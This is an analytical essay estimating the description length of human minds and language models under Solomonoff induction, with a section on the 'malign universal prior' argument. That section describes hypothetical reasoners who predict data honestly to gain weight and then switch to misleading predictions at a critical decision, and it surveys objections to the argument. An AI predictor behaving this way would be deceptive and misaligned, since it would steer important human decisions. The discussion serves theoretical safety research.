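The average uses the same weights, and log₂(1/w(A)) takes the place of K(H).

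Suppose that 10¹⁰ bits of a person's description affect how well she reasons, and that another 4 × 10¹⁵ bits could take any values without making her reason worse. Each complete description has a weight of about 2^(−10¹⁰ − 4×10¹⁵). There are 2^(4×10¹⁵) such descriptions, so together they weigh about 2^(−10¹⁰), as much as a single description of 10¹⁰ bits. The irrelevant bits don't reduce the total because each one halves the weight of every description but doubles the number of descriptions.

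The class also contains a single short program, so this is more than an accounting trick. The irrelevant bits can take any values, so they can be the digits of π, which a few hundred bits of code can generate. A program that contains the 10¹⁰ important bits and fills in the rest with digits of π simulates a good reasoner who has never existed. Tao's own description is much longer because it must also specify the accidental details of his brain, which don't follow the digits of π.

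If only some settings of the remaining bits work, the description gets longer, but only logarithmically. If one setting in a thousand gives an acceptable mind, describing the class takes about 10 more bits. Human development is good evidence that the fraction is not tiny, because it has run billions of times, with different accidents each time, and usually produces somebody who can talk and reason. Given a program that generates random people along with their upbringings, specifying someone with a one-in-a-billion talent would add only about 30 bits.

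Branwen asks how much information it takes to describe a specific person, given an average brain. He suspects that it is less than the average brain takes to describe. A person's genome differs from a reference genome by perhaps five million small variants, which take about 125 megabytes to record in one format and possibly only a few megabytes in a better one. Brains also have a lot of redundancy. Patients who lose a whole hemisphere to epilepsy surgery typically recover well, and old people remain themselves while their brains shrink.

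This evidence is suggestive but doesn't fully support the essay's claim. Losing a hemisphere removes about half the synapses, which only reduces 4 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁵. Branwen also cites twin studies in which genes account for about half the variation in an average trait. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, explaining half the variance saves only half a bit per trait, at any level of precision. So a genome and a personality test might tell us roughly what someone is like, but not nearly enough to reproduce her. Branwen calculates that typing at 100 words a minute through every waking moment would produce about 22 gigabytes in a lifetime, far too little to record the synapses. This doesn't matter for a hypothesis generator, which has to be competent but doesn't have to be a particular person.

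A newborn with a stream of experience can be either kind of target. If the stream has to be one person's actual experience, the program must specify all of it. If any good upbringing will do, the same argument about classes applies. Upbringings that teach the same things differ in countless details, and the program needs to specify only what they teach. Landauer's 2 × 10⁹ bits is a rough estimate of the length of that specification, although the program also needs some way of producing things for the child to see and people to talk to.

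### A low, a middle and a high figure

| | Bits | Bytes | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10⁸ | 12.5 megabytes | A newborn from the genome without junk, if the egg and the upbringing cost almost nothing |
| Middle | 10¹⁰ | 1.25 gigabytes | Some capable adult |
| High | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 500 terabytes | One particular person, synapse by synapse |

The middle figure of 10¹⁰ bits is the sum of 6 × 10⁹ for the whole genome, 2 × 10⁹ for a lifetime's memory, and a guess of 2 × 10⁹ for the egg, the upbringing, the room and the code that turns the person's ideas into probabilities. If Smith is right about junk DNA, including it makes the total several billion bits too high. Skills that Landauer's tests missed could cause a larger error. If an adult has learned 10¹³ bits, the top of Smith's range for memory, the total is too low by a factor of a thousand.

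## Could a much shorter program produce a mind by running a universe?

The middle figure of 10¹⁰ bits for a capable adult covers a genome, the contents of an egg and the lessons of an upbringing. Physics produced all three from the early universe, so a program could leave them out and simulate the universe from its beginning until people appeared. The program would take a very long time to run, but running time again doesn't count against it. Whether it would be much shorter than 10¹⁰ bits depends mainly on how many bits it needs to locate a person in the simulation.

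### Laws, a starting state and an address

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes a comment in which Dai divides the length of such a program into three parts:

K(laws) + K(starting state | laws) + K(pointer | laws and starting state)

The pointer says where and when to look in the simulated universe, and how to turn what is there into output.

A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue puts the laws of physics at a few kilobytes. Nobody has a complete theory to check this against, but even a tenfold error would hardly matter next to 10¹⁰ bits. The early universe was hot and nearly uniform, so its description should also be short, apart from slight irregularities that later grew into galaxies. On the usual account those irregularities arose by chance, and specifying chance outcomes takes up most of the description's length.

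An address within the universe takes few bits. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and log₂ 10⁸⁰ is about 266, so 266 bits can pick out any one of them. A far finer address would specify a cell one Planck length across (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, a scale at which present theories break down) during a single Planck time (5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds). The observable universe has room for about 8.5 × 10¹⁸⁴ such cells, and about 8 × 10⁶⁰ Planck times have passed since the Big Bang. That makes about 7 × 10²⁴⁵ combinations of place and moment, so specifying one takes about 820 bits, or a hundred characters of plain text.

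The pointer must also specify what to do at that address. If it reads a brain directly, it must find the neurons and define which physical changes count as firing. Listing the positions of 10¹¹ neurons would take hundreds of billions of bits, so the program would need a short rule for recognizing them. A hypothesis generator is easier to read, because the person can write her answers down. The program could copy a building that contains a researcher, paper and a computer, run the copy separately, set one row of switches in it to match the data, and read her answers from another row. The hardest part to estimate is the length of a description of the switches in terms of atoms. If that description takes ten kilobytes, the whole program comes to about 10⁵ bits, a hundred-thousandth of the middle figure.

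The idea of running a universe and then reading out an observer comes from attempts to work out how likely one is to be a given observer. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that people should reason as if they were randomly selected observers. It replaces whole observers with single moments of consciousness and weights them by the universal prior. *Problems with the Universal Distribution* develops a similar proposal of Dai's and conjectures that no other program so short could produce a pattern as complex as a conscious moment. Under this proposal, an observer's weight depends on the universe's weight and on the fraction of the universe's resources that the observer takes up. Doubling the number of places where a program could read off the same thoughts doubles their combined weight, which is equivalent to shortening their description by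 one bit.

These writers assume, though nobody has shown, that the shortest program keeps the universe and the address separate. A shorter program might use the same code for both, and some addresses are easy to compress, as round numbers are. This is awkward for anthropic reasoning because it implies that people at round-numbered addresses count for more. An upper bound on K(H) remains valid, since finding a shorter program could only lower it.

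### When the address is longer than the universe

A few kilobytes of physics could contain a mind that takes 4 × 10¹⁵ bits to list because, as Yudkowsky explains, a part can be far more complex than the whole. A short program can print every possible book, but a program that prints only one particular book needs extra bits to specify which one. If the digits of π behave like random digits, as most mathematicians expect, *Hamlet* occurs among them in any numerical code. A passage n digits long typically first appears around the 10ⁿ-th digit, so its position is also a number with about n digits, and locating *Hamlet* in π takes about as many bits as writing it out.

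The 820-bit address avoids this problem only if the universe has a single history that follows from its laws and starting state. Tao would then be one of the rare objects that look complicated but have a short program, and 10⁵ bits could specify him exactly. But according to standard quantum mechanics, the laws give only probabilities for many events. A program that reproduces one particular history must also encode the outcomes of those events, which takes log₂(1/p) bits if the outcomes have joint probability p.

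Inheritance shows how quickly this adds up. Each parent passes on one chromosome from each of 23 pairs, so a conception involves 46 two-way choices, even ignoring the swapping of segments between chromosomes. To the extent that these choices are random, specifying them takes 46 bits. A thousand ancestors would take 46,000 bits, and the growth of a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses involves far more chance events. Specifying Tao himself this way, like growing him from his genome, could therefore take nearly as many bits as listing all his synapses.

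Some physicists hold that every outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of reality. On that view, reality as a whole is deterministic and may have a very short description, but the pointer must specify a branch as well as a place. A commenter on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* hopes that counting the ways to specify a moment of experience would reproduce the quantum probabilities. If it did, specifying a branch of probability p would again take log₂(1/p) bits, so moving the chance outcomes into the pointer would save no bits.

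The program can be much shorter if any capable person will do. The digits of π can again stand in for the accidents, and the program can then search the resulting history for a suitable person. Even if such people are very rare, finding one adds few bits. Suppose that intelligent life appears in only one of every 10¹⁰⁰ regions the size of our observable universe. The program can simulate a larger universe, and the person's address grows by log₂ 10¹⁰⁰, or about 332 bits. If life appears in only one of every 10¹⁰⁰⁰ regions, the address grows by about 3,300 bits.

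This search finds intelligent life, though, which need not be human. Evolution is itself a search, so the program needs no extra bits to specify traits that natural selection would favour anywhere. It still needs bits to specify the accidents that separate humans from other species that could reason equally well. Smith's figure of 10⁸ bits for the working part of the genome is a rough upper limit on how many, since many of the genome's details presumably have a function that other intelligent species would share.

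| Who will do | What the program must specify beyond the laws | Rough total in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One particular person | The accidents that shaped her species, her ancestors and her brain | Up to 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Any capable human | The accidents that made humans human | Up to 10⁸ |
| Any capable reasoner | An address and a way to pass data in and out | 10⁵ |

The last row is a guess, because nobody has written the part of the program that passes data in and out. It also needs a correction before it can be compared with 10¹⁰ bits, because a reasoner from another planet would know no English and no history of Earth. She could learn both from the record, but until then she would make worse predictions than a human, and that extra loss is a separate term in the loss bound from the length of her description. Landauer's estimate of a lifetime's memory, 2 × 10⁹ bits, gives a rough idea of how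 much she might have to learn, though predicting most records would require only a small part of it.

### Defining a person by recordings

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to define a goal precisely without listing what is valuable. His definition referred instead to what a person would conclude after long reflection, the kind of approach Bostrom calls indirect normativity, so he needed a mathematical way to refer to a human. He didn't consider the result an adequate way to control an AI, but thought it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to something terrible.

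To specify the person, he proposed to take recordings of her and find the simplest program that fits them. That program, given a powerful computer and plenty of time, would stand in for her. This reverses the usual argument because nobody has to write the program H. The universal prior, combined with enough data, is supposed to select it.

The selection still trades length against log loss, so a model of the person beats a shallow imitation only if it saves more bits on the recordings than it adds in length. At 10 bits of behaviour a second, a model that is 10¹⁰ bits longer needs at least 10⁹ seconds of recordings to make up the difference, or about 48 years of waking life. Brain scans could supply much more information per second, and a shorter description of the person would need less data.

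Even unlimited recordings may select the wrong program. A program that simulates the universe and points to the camera fits them as well as one that simulates the person. But when asked a new question, it outputs whatever the camera recorded next, whether or not that answers the question. The experimenter wants to know what the person *would* have said, and a recording contains only what she did say. Adding many varied questions and answers helps rule out crude imitations, but not a program containing some other intelligent being who can work out what the recordings are for, reproduce them perfectly, and start giving different answers once they end.

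### Reasoners in simpler universes

In 2016 Christiano argued that beings of this kind may make up much of the universal prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument at length, starting with four ways a program could predict what someone will type next. It could simulate the person and her surroundings, the whole Earth, the universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. Xu thinks the universe is probably simpler to specify than the Earth because it had a simpler starting state, although picking out the typing would be very complicated. The fourth program could be the shortest if the other universe has simpler physics.

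Xu illustrates such detours with an imaginary version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's *exec* command runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any program is to type each character of *exec* ten times and put ordinary Python in the quotation marks. A universe whose inhabitants simulate other universes could be a similar shortcut.

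To estimate its length, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers have written the rules in as few as 6 bytes, which Xu counts as 4 bytes of information. A starting pattern of 8 by 8 cells takes another 8 bytes, and instructions to read one cell at regular intervals take up to 2. Allowing some margin, Xu puts the total at perhaps 16 bytes and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000.

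The low end isn't convincing. A 6-byte program needs a language whose built-in operations happen to suit the Game of Life, and Xu gives figures of up to 96 bytes for other machines. Nobody has seen a 64-cell pattern grow into anything intelligent. But the argument can tolerate a large error, because even a thousand bytes is 8,000 bits, far below any estimate for a human mind.

The inhabitants of such a universe might discover its laws and realize that a short program generates it. Their actions would then affect the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior. If they cared about what happens in other universes, they could simulate those universes and find people about to base an important decision on the prior. They could then arrange for some simple feature of their own world to spell out the data those people had seen so far. Their program would gain weight by predicting that data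 correctly. At the critical moment, they would switch to predicting whatever led to the decision they wanted.

Their advantage comes from the pointer. A program that simulates our universe directly has to specify one camera among all the places it could read from, most of which are in empty space or inside stars. The inhabitants of the other universe consider only places where someone is making a decision, and they find the camera by thinking, which adds nothing to the program's length. They can also ignore everyone whose reference machine makes the inhabitants' own universe hard to describe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to bother with. Together these restrictions save 30 to 40 bits. Dai adds that a civilization could run a trillion simulations of the same decision-maker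 at once. If both universes had the same laws and equally simple starting states, each simulation would have about the same weight as the original, so the trillion copies would add another 40 bits to the advantage.

Savings of this size can determine which program is shorter only if the two were already nearly equal in length. Nobody has calculated either length to within a few thousand bits, let alone 40.

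If the argument is right, the reasoners with short descriptions in the table above have their own aims. Xu applies this to Christiano's proposal that a desperate humanity could, as a last resort, let the universal prior define a goal for the entire future. No decision could be more important, so reasoners elsewhere would have a strong incentive to influence it, and the goal would probably reflect the values of some simulated universe.

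The loss bound does little to protect against a few well-chosen lies. If the mixture gives the truth a probability of one in a thousand at a critical moment, it loses about 10 bits. With K(H) at 10¹⁰ bits, the bound allows about a billion such errors relative to a human who got them all right.

### Which step fails?

A simple objection is that a program that predicts honestly for a million steps and then cheats seems to need extra code to specify when to switch, so an honest program should be shorter and get more weight. Xu replies that no such code is necessary, because the program contains only a universe, and its inhabitants decide for themselves when to start cheating.

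Other critics doubt that the inhabitants could control the output. A simple pointer might read a cell from the first moment onwards, long before life evolves there. Xu answers that a program that predicts a particular person's typing also has to start at an awkward time, and that some very large numbers have short descriptions. A deeper version of the objection is that the inhabitants can't tell from inside their world which of its features the program prints. For every program that prints a 1 when a certain cell is on, an equally short one prints a 0, so not knowing which state means 1 would halve the inhabitants' weight, a loss of one bit. They could send their message through many features at once, since they need to reach only a small fraction of the possible pointers. It is unclear whether they could cover enough pointers without wrecking their own world, and this looks like one of the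 weakest steps in the argument.

It is also unclear whether civilizations would want to run these simulations. The simulations would take resources that the inhabitants could use at home, and civilizations with opposite aims might cancel each other out. Xu suggests that a hundred rival civilizations could each act with a probability of 1 per cent, so that they rarely interfere with one another. This would require a great deal of trust between civilizations that can never communicate.

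In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist questions whether the inhabitants could understand their targets well enough, since their universe is computable and the universal prior is not. The argument therefore needs a gap between the computing power required to use the prior and that required to understand it well enough to control it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. This makes a gap plausible here but doesn't establish one.

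The loss bound supports another reply, that the influence should fade over time. Each time these reasoners mislead the mixture, they lose weight to programs that predicted correctly, so they should have little left after a long enough record with frequent checks. Wyeth adds that if the moments worth interfering with are ones a short description can pick out, there can't be many of them, because there are few short descriptions, so they should become rarer as the record grows. Neither argument helps much with a single irreversible decision, after which there may be no chance to learn from the mistake.

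Wyeth's post is the latest entry in *Malign Prior Arguments*, LessWrong's index of the debate, which was last edited in February 2026. Wyeth used to think the argument was mistaken, because if the evidence suggests that we live in a simulation, we should believe it too, and no attack has taken place. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction doesn't treat itself as part of the world. A person isn't surprised that her observations come from the eyes of a thinking being, since only a thinking being could ask where they come from. To the inductor, a camera attached to a computer is one of countless places the data might have come from, and a story about beings who choose to simulate decision-makers seems to explain why the data come from that one.

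Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work. The other universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early (or the pointer to the right time becomes long), and have enough computing power for many simulations. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about other universes. Our own universe has to be computable, and preferably simple, or they would need far more simulations to include it. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

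Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, believes that the argument doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. A reviewer of Xu's essay similarly traces the problem to three features that other predictors could share: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of the predictor's own observations, and enough intelligence to reason about possible simulators. If they are right, a different measure of simplicity wouldn't necessarily remove the problem.

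One candidate is a measure that counts running time. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a "speed prior" based on the fastest way of computing them. In Xu's description, it adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. For a universe like the Game of Life, 10³⁰⁰ steps would add only about 1,000 bits. The penalty could be much larger for our own universe. The standard way to simulate n two-state quantum particles exactly on an ordinary computer tracks 2ⁿ numbers, so the penalty is at least about n bits, and the observable universe has some 10⁸⁰ atoms. By contrast, updating a brain's 10¹⁴ synapses a thousand times a second for 30 years takes about 10²⁶ steps, which adds 86 bits. Unless someone finds a much faster way to simulate quantum physics, the direct description of a human,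 at around 10¹⁰ bits, has a far smaller total under a speed prior than a program that finds one by running our universe.

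## How many bits describe a learned model?

A language model could take the simulated person's place in the mixture. Language models are neural networks that predict the next token of a text (a word or part of a word), so they already output probabilities. They can also write hypotheses on request. The loss bound still holds when H is a language model.

K(H) is also easier to estimate for a model than for a person, because anyone can download a published model and count its bits, while estimates for a brain depend on guesses about synapses and memory. For example, the smallest version of Llama 2, which Meta published in 2023, has 7 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

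### Counting the weights

At 16 bits each, 7 billion weights take 1.12 × 10¹¹ bits, or 14 gigabytes. The program also needs code to do the network's arithmetic, but this code is short. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that its Python scripts are 2,080 to 8,376 bits long. Those scripts rely on large software libraries, so a bare reference machine would need more code, though still very little compared with 10¹¹ bits.

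Lossless compression shortens the file somewhat. In one common 16-bit format, eight bits of each weight record its order of magnitude. Most weights in a trained network have similar magnitudes, so *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) estimates that those eight bits carry only two or three bits of information, and that the whole weight carries 10 to 12. At that rate, Llama 2 would take 9 to 10.5 gigabytes. Ordinary file compressors do worse. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tried two of them on a small network stored in a different 16-bit format, and they reduced it only to 92 and 89 per cent of its original size.

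Rounding the weights saves much more. According to *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), the best methods use 4 bits per weight or fewer with little loss in performance. At 4 bits, Llama 2 would take about 3.5 gigabytes. Rounding changes the model slightly, but a hypothesis generator doesn't have to be an exact copy. One can then compress the rounded values losslessly, as *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) does when it measures description length.

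All these counts grow with the number of weights, however little the network has learned. Before training, Llama 2's weights were random numbers. They would already have filled a 14-gigabyte file, but a short program could have produced them all from a random seed (the number that starts a pseudorandom generator).

### Describing the training instead

The same idea works for a trained network. A program can contain the training procedure, the random seed and the training data, and reproduce the weights by rerunning the training. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned from the game's rules without human data. Its networks are large, but the rules and the learning procedure are simple to describe, so K is small for the weights too.

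Llama 2 needed about two trillion tokens of training text. How long a description of that text must be depends on what the reader already has. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out that one can specify *Hamlet* by its full text, a compressed file, a download command or just the title. A reference machine with nothing else to read needs the text itself, so the length of the description depends on how far the text can be compressed.

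Prequential coding compresses the data and describes the trained network at the same time. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces it to work by the statisticians Jorma Rissanen in 1978 and Philip Dawid in 1984. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks, the same training procedure and the same random seed. The sender encodes the first block of data using the untrained network's probabilities, which takes as many bits as the network's log loss on that block. The receiver decodes the block, and both sides train their networks on it. The networks are still identical, so the sender can use the improved probabilities to encode the second block, and so on. At the end the receiver has all the data and can finish the training to get the same network as the sender, without receiving any weights.

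Suppose the data are five blocks of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits a character before compression, and the losses are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Block | Bits to send it | Bits if the receiver already had the final network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 5 | 2,200 | 2,000 | 200 |
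| Total | 19,700 | 10,000 | 9,700 |

If the network has a million weights, storing them at 16 bits each takes 16 million bits. But a training program can reproduce them exactly from 19,700 bits, so their Kolmogorov complexity K is at most 19,700 bits plus the length of that program.

Researchers often estimate the network's own description length by subtracting the 10,000 bits that describe the data from the total of 19,700, which leaves 9,700. Finzi and colleagues explain why this estimate isn't a proven bound. The 19,700 and the 10,000 are both upper bounds on the true complexities, and the difference between two upper bounds needn't be an upper bound itself. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that the difference does, on average, bound the network's description length if the final network fits its training labels almost perfectly. Their bound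 is for a code based on how likely the training procedure is to produce each network, which the receiver would have to know. It also doesn't cover a typical language model, because much of a text's wording remains unpredictable even after training.

### Early results, and what they left out

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, asked whether networks with millions of weights could still compress data when the network's own description counted toward the total length. They used two standard sets of labelled images, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (50,000 colour photographs in ten categories). In their setup, a sender transmits only the labels to a receiver who already has the images. Without a model, the sender needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per label.

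| How the labels are sent | MNIST, thousands of bits | CIFAR10, thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Network first, at 32 bits a weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Network first, with pruned or rounded weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Prequential coding | 4.1 | 45.3 |

Sending the weights first took more bits than using no model, even after the usual pruning and rounding. Another scheme trains only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers and generates all the weights from them and a random seed. These numbers took about 9,300 bits for MNIST and 93,000 for CIFAR10, not counting the bits still needed for the labels, but the networks identified only 90 and 70 per cent of new images correctly. Prequential coding cut the MNIST labels to 2 per cent of their original length, with a network that identified 99.5 per cent of new digits correctly. At the start, however,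 a large network has trained on few examples and can do worse than guessing. On CIFAR10, one network's predictions beat guessing after about 1,000 images, but it took 5,000 to make up for the bits lost before that. Switching between several versions of the network reduces this loss.

These figures are conditional complexities, because they exclude the bits needed to describe the training images. A program for the universal prior would have to include the images unless background information supplied them. The 60,000 MNIST images have 28 by 28 pixels at 8 bits each, for a total of 376 million bits. Compression would have to shrink them more than fortyfold to get below the 8.6 million bits of uncompressed weights. Without background information, describing the training run therefore probably takes more bits than storing the network.

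The same is true of Llama 2. Delétang and colleagues found that it can compress Wikipedia text to about 0.7 bits per character. If its two trillion training tokens average four characters each and compress equally well, the compressed training text takes about 6 × 10¹² bits, or 700 gigabytes, fifty times the size of the weights. The prequential total would be higher, because the untrained network predicted the first part of the text badly.

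The calculation changes if the text is part of the record that the inductor has to predict, because every predictor incurs some loss on the text. An untrained network with its training procedure is a short program in the mixture, and its log loss on the record is the prequential total. The network learns its weights as it predicts the record, so the program doesn't have to include them.

### Compression with the model included

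Delétang and colleagues measured how well existing language models compress data. They used arithmetic coding, which turns any predictor into a compressor whose output is at most a couple of bits longer than the predictor's log loss. Their text data was the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. They reported each result with and without counting the model's size.

| Compressor | Compressed size without the model | With the model |
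|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Small network, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Llama 2 compressed the text to less than half the size that LZMA2 did, even though it processed only 2,048 bytes at a time and LZMA2 could use the whole file. Adding Llama 2's 14 gigabytes of weights made the total fourteen times the size of the original file. The small network did best when model size was included, but the researchers had given it an advantage by training it on the first tenth of the same file.

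The Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter set up in 2006 to reward better compression of Wikipedia text, counts the size of the decompressor for the same reason. The universal prior uses the same accounting. Without that rule, an entrant could put the whole text in the decompressor and submit an empty archive. Language models raise a milder version of this problem. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its 8.3 per cent result may come partly from passages stored in its weights.

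A large model needs a lot of data before its better compression makes up for its length. Llama 2 saved 81 megabytes per gigabyte of text compared with the small network. At that rate, the savings would match the 14 gigabytes of its 16-bit weights after about 170 gigabytes of text, or after about 43 gigabytes if the weights were stored in 4 bits. On a terabyte of text, the 16-bit weights would add only 1.4 percentage points to the compression rate.

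### Close to one bit per weight

The shortest measured descriptions of large models now come from the method Qiu and colleagues call requential coding. It works like prequential coding, except that it replaces the real training data with a substitute that takes few bits to send and trains a network about equally well.

The sender has two networks, a teacher that trains on real text and a student that the receiver will reproduce. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text. The receiver can generate the same list from the shared seed. The sender chooses a batch by a rule that makes the choices follow the teacher's probabilities, and transmits only its number. Both copies of the student then train on that batch. If the teacher's probabilities are Q and the student's are P, the number takes about

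KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q log₂(Q/P)

bits, plus an overhead that is negligible for large batches. Suppose the student gives the next symbol even odds between A and B, while the teacher gives A a probability of 3/4. Sending an actual symbol would take 1 bit, but the formula gives only 0.19. Once the two networks agree, it gives zero, however unpredictable the text still is.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on networks with 100 million weights, trained on two billion tokens of text or images. The prequential code took more than 32 bits per weight, while the requential code took fewer than 4. For language models with around a billion weights, trained on about 20 tokens per weight (a ratio that makes good use of computing power), the requential code took roughly one bit per weight, and the number of bits per weight fell as the models grew. At equal performance, larger networks had shorter codes than smaller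 ones.

The method describes the student, not the teacher, and the code grows with every training step even if later training erases what the student learned earlier. Finding the numbers to send would also take impossibly long, so the researchers calculated the code's length without producing the code. This difficulty doesn't affect K, which requires only that a short program exists.

| Counting a model with 7 billion weights | Bits | Which model it describes |
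|---|---|---|
| Training program, seed and compressed text | 6 × 10¹² | Llama 2 exactly |
| Weights at 16 bits | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | Llama 2 exactly |
| Weights after lossless compression | 7 to 8.4 × 10¹⁰ | Llama 2 exactly |
| Weights at 4 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | A close copy |
| Requential coding at 1 bit a weight | 7 × 10⁹ | A similar model with less training |

The last row is an extrapolation. Llama 2 was trained on about 14 times as much text as a ratio of 20 tokens per weight would give, so a student of the same quality would need a longer code. Otherwise, the table follows the pattern of the brain estimates, in which describing one particular mind took far more bits than describing some adequate mind. A random seed can fill in the accidental details of a network, much as the digits of π could fill in those of a brain.

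Seven billion bits is close to the middle estimate of 10¹⁰ for a capable adult. The match is partly a coincidence, because Llama 2 is a small model by current standards and a weak substitute for a good scientist. A model with a hundred times as many weights might take up to a hundred times as many bits.

All these figures may also be far above the true K, because K ignores running time. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the later states of a simple cellular automaton, a row of cells that all follow one short rule. With little computing power, the networks did best by learning a growing collection of patterns and how they interact, which took many bits. Above a certain threshold, a network that worked through the intermediate states suddenly did better with a much shorter description, probably because it had learned the rule. A program that produced human text by simulating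 physics would be the extreme case of a short description that needs a lot of computation.

### Human thinking or only human writing?

Training adjusts a language model only to predict text, and most of what people think while solving a problem never gets written down. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes the weights as encoding information about the training data in the form of a probability distribution over token sequences. On this view, a 7-billion-bit model might be a short description of how people write but contain little information about how they come up with ideas.

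Llama 2's training text takes about 200 times as many bits as its weights at 4 bits each, so the model must have kept mostly regularities and lost most of the particular wording. Some of those regularities come from thinking. For example, a program can predict the last line of a calculation much more easily if it can do the calculation. Llama 2 also compressed small patches of photographs better than PNG, a format designed for images, which suggests that it had learned some ways of finding patterns that aren't specific to prose.

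A low loss on text is weak evidence of good thinking, because failing to predict ideas adds little to the loss. Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long and a model's loss on it is 3 bits per token, or 3,000 bits in total. Suppose also that knowing the proof's central idea in advance would save 30 bits. A model that writes fluent mathematics but never finds the idea would then have a loss only about 1 per cent higher than one that always finds it.

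For Solomonoff induction, a model's value depends on its description length K(H) and on q_H(h), the probability that it proposes the right hypothesis h, not on whether it reaches h the way a person would. If a person thinks of h one time in a thousand and the model one time in a billion, picking out h takes about 10 bits with the person and 30 with the model. Those 20 extra bits hardly matter if the model's own description is billions of bits shorter, so a model could be a much worse thinker than a person and still give h a shorter total description.

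The model has to propose the idea at least sometimes, and this is hard to check. Observing a one-in-a-billion proposal takes something like a billion samples. Testing the model on famous discoveries doesn't help, because its training text probably described them and the model may only be repeating that text. A fair test would use hypotheses that people came up with after the training text was collected.

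## When does the human route beat a short program?

Whether H is a person or a language model, the universal prior gives no special treatment to hypotheses that come through H. A program that simply states a hypothesis h competes with one that specifies H and then picks h out of what H proposes, and the shorter of the two gets more weight. Let the direct program, which contains nothing like a general human mind, be d bits long. The human route takes K(H) bits to specify the person and another g = −log₂ q_H(h) bits to pick out the idea. Every extra bit halves a description's weight, so the odds are

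(direct program) : (human route) = 2^(−d) : 2^(−K(H)−g) = 2^(K(H)+g−d) : 1

Using the person to generate this hypothesis saves d − g bits. The human route gives a shorter description only if that saving is greater than K(H).

New data can't shift these odds, because both routes end in the same hypothesis and so give the same probabilities. The person may get a hint from earlier data, which would reduce g, but g can't fall below zero. The human route therefore loses whenever d is less than K(H), even if the person is certain to think of h.

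This rules out most hypotheses anyone could write down. The person writes each hypothesis as a program, and a direct program can contain a copy of that text. So d is at most about the length of the text, unless the text includes a simulated mind. Suppose K(H) is 6 × 10⁸ bits, the 75 megabytes that Yudkowsky's dialogue allows for a newborn's wiring. The human route can then be shorter only for hypotheses with more than 75 megabytes of code. Typing that much at 100 words a minute would take about a year of full-time work.

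### A law of physics and a town

The lengths in this table are illustrative. The figure for K(H) favors the human route because it is lower than the middle estimate of 10¹⁰ bits for a capable adult.

| | A physical law | A town's affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct program, d | 5,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Picking h out of H's proposals, g | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Human route, K(H) + g | 600,001,000 | 600,010,000 |
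| Shorter route | Direct, by 599,996,000 | Human, by 399,990,000 |

The law might be a set of equations for electric and magnetic fields. A thousand bits is about 125 characters, enough to remind an educated person which equations to write. The simulation's random digits spell out any particular note of that length with probability 2^(−1000), so if the note leads the person to h, g is about 1,000. The odds in favour of the direct program are 2^599,996,000 to 1, a number with about 180 million digits. A genius who needed no reminder would shorten the human route by only 1,000 bits.

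One simulated person can generate many hypotheses, so when a record requires several, the human route is shorter if the sum of d − g over all of them exceeds K(H). Each law like this one saves 4,000 bits, so it would take 150,000 of them to offset K(H). Even that number is too low, because direct programs for 150,000 laws could share a great deal of code.

The town is different because people already know a lot about towns. Suppose the council closes the high street to cars, and the hypothesis has to predict what shopkeepers, drivers and councillors will do next. The person already understands parking, rent and local grudges, so half a page about the town might be enough. With unlimited time, the person can turn that understanding into a detailed model. A program without a mind in it would have to contain all that knowledge, which takes 125 megabytes in this example.

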